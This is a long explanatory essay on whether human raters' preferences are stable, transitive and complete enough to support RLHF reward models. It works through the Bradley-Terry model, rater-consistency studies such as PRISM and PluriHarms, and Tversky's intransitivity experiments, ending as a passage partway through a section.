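# Can human raters give reward models stable and complete preferences?

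## What does a reward model assume about raters' preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it when they cannot write a rule for what makes an output good. For example, nobody has a test for whether a reply is kind or an explanation is clear, but people can usually say which of two replies they like better, and RLHF relies on that ability. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) traces the method to 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues and to InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that made it standard for language models.

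Developers pay or recruit raters to judge a model's outputs. They use these judgments to train a reward model, a second model that gives every output a single number for how good it is. Such numbers can't match every set of preferences. For example, if a rater prefers reply A to B, B to C and C to A, no three numbers will fit her answers.

### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

Training starts with a language model that already follows instructions. In a pairwise comparison, the model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. *Lecture 2* of Lambert's online course on RLHF uses a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One reply explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones; the other says the cause is light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The rater picks the first. Many interfaces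 also ask how much better the chosen reply is. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale without a tie that Anthropic used in its early work on Claude. Most training then discards the strength of the preference and keeps only which reply the rater chose.

Developers then fit the reward model to these choices. They usually take a language model, add a final layer that outputs one number, and train the whole model until the chosen replies tend to score higher than the rejected ones.

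In the last step the chatbot writes replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the chatbot towards replies with high scores. The algorithm maximises

average score − β × KL(new model, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities for replies have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. Raheja and Pochhi give the exact solution: the best new model multiplies each reply's old probability by exp(score/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. (exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z.) Take two replies that were equally likely at the start, one of which scores 1 point higher. With β at 1, the trained chatbot gives the higher-scoring reply 2.7 times as often as the other. With β at 0.1 it does so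 about 22,000 times as often. A modest error in the scores can become a large difference in what the chatbot writes.

It is hard to establish how much of the judging people still do in 2026. Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI judgments behind the latest models is unknown, and that no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods behind them. Where a program can check the answer, as with a maths problem or an instruction to write in lowercase, developers can reward correct answers directly or build the chosen-and-rejected pairs automatically. Many newcomers also have another AI model do the comparing, partly because a small contract for human comparisons costs about $500,000. Developers still use human comparisons where no answer is correct, and in *Lecture 8* Lambert gives the examples of which poem is better and which tone is kinder.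 Firms also pay for human comparisons to test finished models. Arena, which began as a public site where visitors compare two chatbots' answers, reached annualised revenue of roughly $100 million in 2026, about eight months after it started selling such tests.

### The formula that turns choices into scores

A rater's answer is a choice, and the reward model has to produce a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians have long used to rank sports teams from match results. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two replies, then

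P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where the left side is the probability that a rater picks A. Only the gap between the scores counts, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. With a gap of 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 gives a 73% chance that the rater picks A.

To fit the scores, developers look for the ones that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The probabilities of many separate choices multiply, so it is easier to take logarithms and add. Flipping the sign turns the result into a loss, a quantity for training to make small. For one comparison it is

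loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

| Score gap, A minus B | Chance that the rater picks A | Loss if she picks A | Loss if she picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

If 100 raters judge the same pair and 73 pick A, the average loss is lowest when the reward gap between A and B is log(73/27), or about 1. If 95 pick A, the best gap is close to 3. The method therefore uses only the rate of disagreement among raters to measure how far apart the two responses are.

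The formula also constrains choices across pairs. If A scores 1 point higher than B, and B scores 1 point higher than C, then A scores 2 points higher than C, and raters must pick A over C 88% of the time. If they picked A only 60% of the time, the order A, B, C would still hold, but no set of scores would reproduce the percentages for all three pairs.

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) state the assumptions about raters that lead to this formula. Every reply has a fixed true score for its prompt. A rater perceives each reply's score with some error and picks the reply that seems to score higher. The difference between her two errors follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal distribution. The probability that she picks reply A over reply B is then given by the Bradley-Terry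 formula. Using a normal distribution instead gives a closely related model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Developers can therefore change the assumed distribution of the errors, but both models require a fixed true score for each reply.

Direct Preference Optimization, a popular shortcut, also makes this assumption, even though it trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Raheja and Pochhi show that its loss comes from rewriting the same Bradley-Terry formula in other terms.

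### Stability, transitivity and completeness

For a fixed score to describe a rater, her preferences need three properties.

Stability means that a rater gives the same answer when asked the same question later, even if the wording or the order of the options has changed. A rater who picks the scattering explanation of the blue sky on Monday should pick it again on Friday, even if it now appears second on the screen.

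Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe and gets a precise reply (A), a friendly one (B) and a short one (C). If a rater prefers A to B and B to C, transitivity requires that she also prefer A to C. If she instead picks C over A because she is now thinking about length, her preferences form a cycle.

Completeness requires that, for every pair of replies, a rater either prefers one or finds the two equally good. Suppose a user asks whether her dog would have lived if she had gone to the vet sooner. One reply gently tells her that it probably would have, and the other comforts her without answering the question. A rater may find neither reply better and still refuse to call them equal, because the first is more honest and the second is kinder. Philosophers call such a pair incomparable.

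Completeness looks like the least demanding of the three, and people get by without it in daily life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone choosing among five objects who knows which one she likes best and doesn't need to rank the other four. A reward model, however, assigns a number to every reply it receives, so any two replies are either ranked or tied.

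### Why a single score needs complete and transitive preferences

A classical result in choice theory is that, for a finite set of options, a score matching a person's preferences exists if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive. A score matches when one option scores at least as high as another exactly when the person finds the first at least as good as the second.

*Theory of Choice*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, constructs the score by counting. Each option gets one point for every option, itself included, that it is at least as good as. If a person ranks three replies A, B, C from best to worst, A gets 3 points, B gets 2 and C gets 1. This method always works. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x is also at least as good as everything y is at least as good as, so x's score cannot be lower than y's. If x is strictly better, its score is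 higher, because x gets a point for itself and y gets none for x. Completeness guarantees that every pair falls under one of these cases, so the scores never rank a pair that the person left unranked. Conversely, any preferences that match a set of numbers must be complete and transitive, because one of any two numbers is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large" is transitive.

The count gives misleading scores when preferences break the conditions. In a cycle of three replies, each is at least as good as itself and one other, so all three get 2 points and appear tied, even though the rater had a clear preference between every pair. Two incomparable replies get 1 point each, so they also appear tied, even though the rater denied that they were equally good.

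*An Elementary Proof That Well-Behaved Utility Functions Exist* (Voorneveld and Weibull, 2016) builds a utility function from the idea that the better an option is, the larger the set of options worse than it. The proof needs a condition beyond completeness and transitivity only when the set of options is too large to list. Chatbot replies of limited length, written from a fixed vocabulary, form a finite set, so those two conditions are enough for a utility function to exist.

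The theorem assumes stability without stating it, because it concerns only one set of preferences. A rater whose preferences change between Monday and Friday may have a score that fits each day's preferences but no single score that fits both.

The theorem also provides less than Bradley-Terry does. It yields only an order, so scores of 100, 7 and 0 would represent A, B and C as well as 3, 2 and 1. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only an order, since it is used to identify the better reply. That is true for a developer who generates several replies and keeps the top one, but not for the training objective above, where the size of the gap between scores determines how strongly the chatbot comes to favour a reply.

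Lambert says RLHF relies on a stronger theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 for choices under uncertainty. It adds two conditions to completeness and transitivity, and in his view "essentially none" of them hold for raters, because preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question frames the choice, and can become intransitive when the choice is complex. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the problem to mathematics that engineers developed for control problems, in which the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. A rater's standards may shift during a long batch, but training treats each of her answers as independent of the rest. These are arguments about the premises, and experiments are needed to measure how far raters depart from them.

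### A slip, or no preference at all?

Suppose a rater picks A on Monday and B on Friday. She may prefer A and have picked B by mistake because she was tired or misread a sentence. The Bradley-Terry model allows for such mistakes. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the model implies that she will still pick B 27% of the time. With more comparisons, the mistakes average out and the estimated gap in reward approaches the true one.

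She may instead have had no settled preference, and answered based on whatever stood out at the time, perhaps the order of the replies or the last pair she had judged. In that case, the fixed true score that Sun and colleagues' formula assumes doesn't exist, but the fitting procedure still returns a number. If a rater with no view always picks the reply on the left, and the software puts A on the left in 73% of showings, the estimated gap in scores is 1. A rater who truly prefers A but picks the other reply by mistake 27% of the time would produce the same estimate. Collecting more answers from the rater with no view makes the estimate more precise, but it still measures only how often A appeared on the left.

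A rater who has not yet worked out what she thinks falls between these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's preferences: those that reflection would close in exactly one way, those that it could close in several ways, and those that nothing closes because the person cannot weigh the advantages on a common scale. In the first case, the rater has a true score that a more careful question might elicit, but in the other two no such score exists yet.

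Most preference data cannot distinguish between these explanations, because raters usually judge each pair only once. Sun and colleagues note that a typical dataset with N replies holds only N/2 comparisons, so each reply appears in just one. They contrast this with Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), where 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. A cycle needs at least three comparisons that share replies. If every reply appears in a single pair, no cycle can show up, even if the raters' preferences are cyclic, and any scores that rank each chosen reply above its rival fit the data perfectly. Unstable answers also go undetected when raters judge each pair only once, and an interface without a "tie" or "cannot say" button hides incomplete preferences.

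Some projects collect several judgments per prompt. Lambert and colleagues describe a procedure in which raters score six or more outputs and then rank them all. Six outputs yield 15 pairs, but a ranking is always transitive, so a rater who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A cannot record that cycle.

A reward model can learn from such thin data because it scores replies by their features, so what it learns from one pair carries over to similar text. This pools many raters' answers about many pairs, which mixes different sources of inconsistency. Lambert and colleagues put the agreement between reward models and people at roughly 60 to 75%. This low figure does not settle whether replies have fixed scores. On pairs with a true gap of 1, even a flawless reward model would match only 73% of choices, because raters sometimes make mistakes. Raters with no settled preferences could produce the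 same percentage. To distinguish mistakes from unsettled preferences, researchers would need to show the same rater the same pair twice, with the order or wording changed the second time.

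## How steady are raters' answers, and why do they change?

Researchers can check the consistency of raters' answers in two ways. They can measure agreement between raters, which is how often two raters make the same choice when shown the same pair of replies, or test-retest agreement, which is how often one rater repeats her choice when shown the same pair again. Most published figures measure agreement between raters, because asking a rater the same question again costs as much as asking a new one, and developers rarely pay for it.

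### Agreement between raters

In 2022, OpenAI's researchers reported that InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and Anthropic's researchers reported that they agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports a similar figure. Three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and two experts judging the same pair chose the same report 71.4% of the time. Because two people choosing at random would agree half the time, researchers often quote Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa in this study was 0.428 overall, and it was higher for law and regulation (0.503) than for the arts (0.348).

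These figures measure agreement between raters, not the stability of each rater's answers. If one rater always prefers the shorter reply and another always prefers the longer, they disagree on every pair that differs only in length, yet each would give the same answers next week. If fifty raters have no view about a pair and all pick the reply on the left, they agree perfectly, but all fifty would pick the other reply if the software swapped the two.

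Under the Bradley-Terry model, if all raters share one score and differ only through random mistakes, a rater should agree with her own earlier answers as often as she agrees with another rater. For example, if A scores 1 point higher than B, any rater picks A 73% of the time. Two raters both pick A with probability 0.73 × 0.73 and both pick B with probability 0.27 × 0.27, so they agree 61% of the time. A rater who judges the pair on two different days also agrees with herself 61% of the time, if her errors on those days are independent. If she agrees with herself more often than with others, she probably has a steady view of her own, which a shared score leaves out. Testing for this requires measuring both agreement rates on the same pairs.

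Some disagreement seems to come from steady individual views. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) split the variation in one set of labels into parts due to the items, the raters, and how particular raters agreed with each other. Hard items explained some of the disagreement, but much of it came from raters' lasting habits and from pairs of raters who reliably agreed or disagreed. This was a single case study, and other labelling tasks may differ.

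Averages can also be stable when individual raters' answers aren't. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), raters compared ways of placing advertisements in chatbot replies. The researchers repeatedly split the judgments into random halves and estimated the preferences from each half. The reliability of the estimates was about 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Another batch of judgments from similar people would therefore give nearly the same averages. But reliability could be just as high if every rater chose at random, as long as all raters had the same probability of choosing each option.

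### The same question three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) measured how consistently raters repeat their own judgments, which studies report less often. Its raters compared pairs of replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. In each pair, one reply drew on stored facts about the rater and the other did not. Raters could call either reply much better or slightly better, or declare a tie. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

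| First answer | Same reply preferred three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Both together | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The conditions favoured steady answers. The raters were judging help with their own questions, so they had more reason to care than someone paid to judge help with a stranger's. An AI model had also screened 100 candidate pairs for each rater and kept the 15 with the largest relevant differences. Even so, about a third of the choices had changed three days later. Some of these changes may have been only from "slightly better" to "about the same", since a choice counted as stable only if the rater preferred the same reply both times.

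If the 75 comparisons were independent, the 68% figure would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The true margin is wider because only ten people supplied the comparisons. The 15-point difference between "much" and "slightly" has a margin of about 22 points, so it could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless acted on it by testing their reward model only on clear preferences, which made up 291 of the 673 pairs in which the rater had preferred one reply. If the difference is real, it counts against the common practice of discarding preference strength before training, since strength would show which answers are likely to stay the same.

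Two very different raters could each have a repeat rate of 68%. The first leans towards one reply in every pair and picks it 80% of the time, so her repeat rate is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The second has a firm preference on 36% of pairs and chooses at random on the other 64%, which gives 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68. The Bradley-Terry model describes the first rater well, but for the second it assigns scores to many pairs on which she has no preference. Repeating the pair in different words might distinguish the two raters. Asking a third time in the same words would not, because both would give the same answer all three times on 52% of pairs.

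### Why people change their answers

Survey researchers and psychologists have studied changes in people's answers since the 1960s. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that reward model developers should have taken more notice of the results.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews in which the same Americans had answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On several issues, respondents' first answers poorly predicted their next ones. On a question about the government's role in housing and electric power, answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart, whereas gradual changes of opinion would have made them match less well. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion on the question and had answered more or less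 at random. Political scientists call such an answer a non-attitude. Later work cited by Ghafouri and colleagues suggests that people give these answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that answers shift sharply when a survey offers "I don't know".

Even people who seem to care about their answers can give inconsistent ones when a question is asked in different ways. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a low chance of a larger win. Many people chose the safer bet when asked which they would rather play, but put a higher price on the riskier one. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. A rater could do the same with chatbot replies, picking A over B in a pairwise comparison and then giving B the higher score out of 100. It would then be unclear which method, if either, had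 measured her real preference.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that wording alone can reverse a choice. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. When one programme would "save 200" for certain and the other was a gamble with the same average result, 72% chose the certain programme. They told another group that 400 people would die under that same programme, and only 22% chose it.

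Slovic concluded in a 1995 paper that people often construct a preference when asked for it, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already have. They use whichever considerations come to mind, and the question influences which ones do. For example, if a chatbot declines to give its opinion of a politician, a rater may find the reply suitably neutral when she is thinking about fairness but evasive when she is thinking about usefulness.

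A constructed preference is a different problem from a non-attitude because it carries some information about what the rater values when a certain consideration is in view. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks reply A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that a developer can defend training on it. They object when her choice depends on something the model should not learn, such as the order of the replies, or when she has no preference at all.

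The analogy with Converse's surveys is limited because his respondents had to recall or invent a view on federal policy, whereas a rater can see both replies, and one of them may simply be wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues say raters probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better, but they expect trouble with judgments of harm, political neutrality, emotional support and controversial advice.

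### Scores for the same thing twice

To test this expectation, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one rater had scored the same or nearly the same thing more than once. Most preference datasets contain no such repeats, so the team used two that do. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains conversations that 1,500 crowdworkers from many countries held with language models, and their score for each reply. For the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 raters score the same 150 prompts for harm, from 0 for completely benign to 100 for the greatest potential harm.

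The team identified similar prompts with software that turns each prompt into a list of numbers and compares the lists. They counted a rater as inconsistent when her scores for two similar items differed by at least 15 points out of 100. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

The researchers picked 44 of the PRISM cases in which the prompt, the reply and the model were identical. The scores differed by 35 points on average, and by as much as 90. The researchers read each case and sorted it into one of four types.

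| Type of response | What lies behind the answer | Cases | Example, with one rater's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | A misreading of the task or the reply | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeats the user's message: 47 and 1 |
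| Genuine preference | A real view, in this case not yet settled | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 |

The types matter because they call for different remedies. Ghafouri and colleagues would drop non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where raters construct their preferences, fix the task where it misleads people, and train on the rest. They add that no test of consistency can detect some problems. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting. Each can apply her own meaning consistently, but a developer who combines their ratings is averaging answers to two different questions.

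PluriHarms examined whether raters score the same request differently when it is reworded. The software had found seven pairs of similar prompts, and the researchers judged that three of these pairs made the same request in different words. On those three, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. In the most extreme case, one rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help in tampering with a nuclear reactor. The request scored 100 asked how to override the boron controls and raise reactivity quickly while ignoring alarms, and the one scored 0 asked how to maximise power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

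The last part of the study asks whether inconsistency changes the overall verdict on a prompt. For each rater, the researchers calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within one harm theme / average variance of equally large random sets of her scores

where the variance measures how widely scores spread around their average, and a theme is a topic such as self-harm or privacy. A ratio near 1 means that her scores within a theme are as scattered as her scores in general. The half of the raters with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The researchers also simulated small panels of five raters and reported that removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Age, education, politics and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so a company could not screen such raters out when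 hiring.

### Problems with the inference

The 44 identical cases show that a rater can give very different scores to the same reply, but not how often this happens. The researchers included a case only if the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the 57% is a share of those cases only. They say they cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are, and they don't report how many identical replies received similar scores. They classified all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but they considered the kind of content when deciding whether a stable preference was plausible, so this result partly reflects their own criteria.

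The rater who scored a greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have had a steady opinion of it but no fixed way to turn that opinion into a number. If she thought the reply was fine but unremarkable, she could give it 100 because nothing was wrong with it, 50 because it was average, or 10 because it did nothing for her. Reward models mostly learn from pairwise comparisons, which don't require raters to choose a number. The scores therefore don't show how often raters would reverse a choice between two replies. The ten people who repeated their comparisons after three days provide more direct evidence of that.

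PRISM's raters may also have scored some identical replies side by side. After the first message of a conversation, the rater saw two replies sampled from the same model, and a model may well produce the same sentence twice when a user says thank you. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the repeated scores as coming from different occasions, but they don't report the time between them. Several of their examples are messages from the middle of a conversation, such as a reply to earlier advice. A person is unlikely to type such a message twice on separate days and get an identical answer both times. If raters did see some of the copies together, different scores for them would still be odd, but they would not show that a preference had changed over time.

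The 19.9% figure may overstate how inconsistent raters were, because about half of the inconsistent PRISM pairs contained replies that differed at least slightly. The prompts were identical in 135 of these 136 pairs, but the replies were identical in only 65. In the rest, the rater may have had a reason to prefer one reply. An appendix gives a much higher rate, 54.9%, for a wider pool of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. The paper also states that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of her own similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with 19.9% overall and looks closer to the result for the wider pool.

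The PluriHarms figure of 35.7% includes some reasonable differences in scores as inconsistencies. It is based on seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers thought that in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asked how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and its partner asked the same about teenagers aged 14 to 16. A rater who scores the first prompt 20 points higher is doing what the researchers expected, but her scores still count toward the 35.7%. By the definitions in their appendix, 106 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies are expected differences of this kind.

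The pairs that the researchers considered equivalent give a fairer estimate, and the 16.7% with gaps of more than 30 points is harder to dismiss. But that figure also depends on one researcher's judgment of which prompts meant the same. The two reactor requests are arguably different, since raising reactivity while ignoring alarms sounds like sabotage, and maximising power output could sound like reckless management. Raters gave the first an average score of 79.6 and the second 64.7. Li and colleagues also had a language model write eleven versions of each starting prompt, in steps from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept up to two versions of each in the final set. Some of the similar pairs may therefore differ in harm because the model wrote them to differ.

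The link between inconsistency and leniency may come partly from the measure. A strict rater who gives every prompt about child abuse 100 has no variance within that theme, so she looks perfectly consistent. A rater who scores the same prompts between 30 and 90, because some ask for worse things than others, looks inconsistent even though her scores contain more information. Dividing by each rater's usual variance corrects for raters who give high scores to everything, but not for those who reach the top of the scale only on the most serious themes. The average ratio was well below 1, so raters' scores did follow the themes to some degree.

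Two of the headline numbers also need adjusting. Li and colleagues state in their abstract that filtering out inconsistent raters shifts the average harm score by over 13 points, but 13.2 is the difference between the average scores of the two halves of raters. Removing one half would move the overall average by roughly 6.6. In the simulation, panels of consistent raters reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%, and panels of inconsistent raters reversed it on 11. That totals 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published 18.6% may be the sum of the two. They also don't report how many verdicts change when a random half of the raters is left out. Some would change anyway with panels of five, especially because they aimed to draw 64% of their prompts from the middle of the harm scale, where raters disagree most.

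Ghafouri and colleagues answer the objection that the raters were not paying attention. They reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and scored clear-cut items consistently, and that the inconsistencies depend on wording and content in ways that random carelessness would not produce. However, they do not show the attentive raters separately in any table, and a rater's attention can lapse on one item and not on another. Their reply is stronger for the equivalent prompts, where the share of large gaps ran from 5% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives to 24.2% for the reactor requests. The same raters scored both, so a few careless people cannot account for the difference, but technical prompts may be harder to read.

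The other objection is that statisticians could handle all this with a richer model of the errors, by adding terms to the reward model for each rater's reliability and each item's difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but give two replies. The first is that no extra term can recover a preference the rater never had. The second is that the errors in PluriHarms lean towards leniency, whereas a standard model assumes they cancel out. The first reply is sound and applies to the coin-tossing rater described earlier. The second depends on the inconsistency ratio, which has a problem at the top of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would produce a better reward model.

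They also estimate the cost of better evidence. Showing raters 5% of their items twice, with at least 20 others in between, would add 500 judgments to a labelling job of 10,000. At $0.50 per judgment, that would add $250 to a $5,000 bill. The repeats would show how often raters contradict themselves on the real task, but finding out why would also require varying the wording.

### Raters under strain

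A rater's answers could also change because she has changed during the work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that people who read distressing material for long periods may come to prefer replies that comfort the user at once and put off practical advice. Unlike a passing lapse, this shift might be shared by many raters, since they may work for the same contractor, on the same schedule, with the same upsetting prompts. They would then all err in the same direction.

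An example with invented numbers shows how strain could affect training. If raters make 20% of their judgments under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting reply, a pair that would have split 50–50 splits 53–47 across all judgments. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this adds 0.12 to the score gap. Training can magnify the shift. With β at 0.1, the trained chatbot's odds of giving the comforting reply rise by a factor of exp(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the shift.

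Raters who share working conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the shift harder to measure but does not change its average size. Nobody has measured this correlation for preference raters.

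Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that distressing work leads raters to prefer comforting replies. They cite reports of psychological strain among content moderators and people who label unsafe material. These show that some data work is distressing, but not that the same people compare chatbot replies or that distress alters their choices. Their planned pilot study would check whether software can reliably detect comforting language in replies from three successive versions of Tulu 3, an openly available language model. They acknowledge that even a positive result would leave the cause unknown, because a company may have trained its chatbot to sound warm on purpose. Their most direct prediction is that a rater's liking for unconditional comfort grows with the amount of distressing material she has read. Testing this would take records of what each rater read and when she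 made each choice, which outside researchers don't have access to.

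## Are one person's choices transitive?

A rater can give the same answers on different days and still have cyclic preferences, which no reward model can represent. Psychologists have argued since 1969 about whether people have such preferences.

### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles on purpose. He offered students choices between five gambles.

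| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each step down the list takes 25 cents off the prize and adds about 4 percentage points to the chance of winning. Students saw the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to see. Tversky expected some students to ignore these differences between neighbouring gambles and take the bigger prize. Between a and e, he expected them to notice the difference and take the better chance.

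Tversky invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a first session and kept the 8 whose choices leaned the way he had predicted. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight chose between the two gambles in every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their earlier answers. One student picked a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but picked e over a 85% of the time. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the student chose it more than half the time. By that rule, six of the eight had cycles, all in the direction he had predicted.

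A second experiment was closer to a rater's job. Students chose which of two college applicants to admit, using scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky told them that intellectual ability mattered most but the scores might not be perfectly reliable. He kept 15 of 36 students after a first session and built sets of applicants to suit the size of difference each student seemed to ignore. In the final session, 30.7% of triples were intransitive, compared with the 19.9% he expected from students with transitive preferences who sometimes chose inconsistently. None of the students had noticed that their choices were intransitive. One student, when shown his own cycles, said he must have made a mistake, but after Tversky explained the rule behind them, the student called it a reasonable way to choose.

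These experiments tested whether cycles could be produced reliably. They provide little evidence about how common cycles are, because Tversky selected both the students and the options. When he tried three sets of gambles on 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with the original set, but only 6 did when he doubled the steps in the chance of winning, and 8 when he shrank the steps in the prize.

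### How three reasonable choices make a cycle

The same thing could happen with chatbot replies. Suppose a user asks why the Roman Republic fell, and a rater compares three answers.

| Reply | Factual errors | Length | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 120 words | Warm |
| B | 2 | 100 words | Curt |
| C | 1 | 200 words | Neutral |

The rater cares most about accuracy, but she ignores a difference of one error because she might have misjudged a claim. If accuracy doesn't decide, she picks the shorter reply, or the warmer one if the lengths are within 50 words of each other. She therefore prefers A to B for its tone, B to C for its length, and C to A for its accuracy. Each choice is easy to defend, and she would make the same choices again tomorrow.

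Her choices can form a cycle even if she considers every quality. Suppose she scores the replies out of 20 for accuracy, brevity and warmth, and gives A 5, 16 and 16, B 10, 16 and 10, and C 15, 10 and 10. She compares two replies one quality at a time and gives large differences disproportionate weight, so that each difference counts as its square. A beats B by 36 to 25, because 6 points of warmth outweigh 5 points of accuracy. B beats C by 36 to 25, because 6 points of brevity outweigh 5 points of accuracy. C then beats A by 100 to 72, because a 10-point gap in accuracy outweighs two 6-point gaps in brevity and warmth. If she had added up each reply's scores instead, A would have had 37, B 36 and C 35, with no cycle.

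Tversky proved a general version of this. Suppose a person compares options quality by quality and adds up the advantages. If the options differ in three or more qualities, her choices are guaranteed to be transitive only if the weight she gives each difference is exactly proportional to its size. He also argued that people are more likely to compare quality by quality when they see one quality at a time, and to value each option as a whole when they see one option at a time. Raters can probably compare two replies quality by quality more easily when they see them side by side, as in a pairwise comparison, than when they rate each reply alone.

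### Why one cycle proves little

Suppose a rater compares A with B, B with C and A with C once each, and her answers form a cycle. She may have made a mistake, and mistakes often produce cycles when the replies are close in quality.

If she picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies that she picks A over C 69% of the time. There are two ways for her answers to form a cycle:

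A over B, B over C, C over A: 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.31 = 11%

B over A, C over B, A over C: 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.69 = 11%

A rater with weak preferences can produce cycles in 22% of her passes through the three pairs, even though an ordinary set of scores describes her choices. A rater who flips a coin for each pair produces a cycle 25% of the time, because 2 of the 8 equally likely patterns are cyclic. The share of cycles therefore hardly distinguishes weak preferences from none.

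The direction of the cycles tells more. The two percentages above are equal for any scores. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of picking A over B are exp(r_A − r_B), so the odds of the first cycle against the second are

exp((r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A)) = exp(0) = 1

If slips are the only cause, cycles should therefore run each way about equally often. Among 100 cycles, a split as uneven as 65 to 35 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. At the rate above, collecting 100 cycles would take about 450 passes. Tversky similarly pointed out that random choices would have given him as many cycles in the opposite direction as in the one he predicted.

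A lasting excess in one direction is thus evidence against Bradley-Terry. It does not follow that the rater's preferences are intransitive.

### Slips, changing rankings or real cycles?

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) argued that psychologists had accepted Tversky's result too quickly. Its main objection was that a person can rank the options transitively every time she chooses and still look cyclic on average, if her ranking changes. The paper gives the example of a professor who teaches in three different buildings and always picks the meeting place nearest to where she has just taught.

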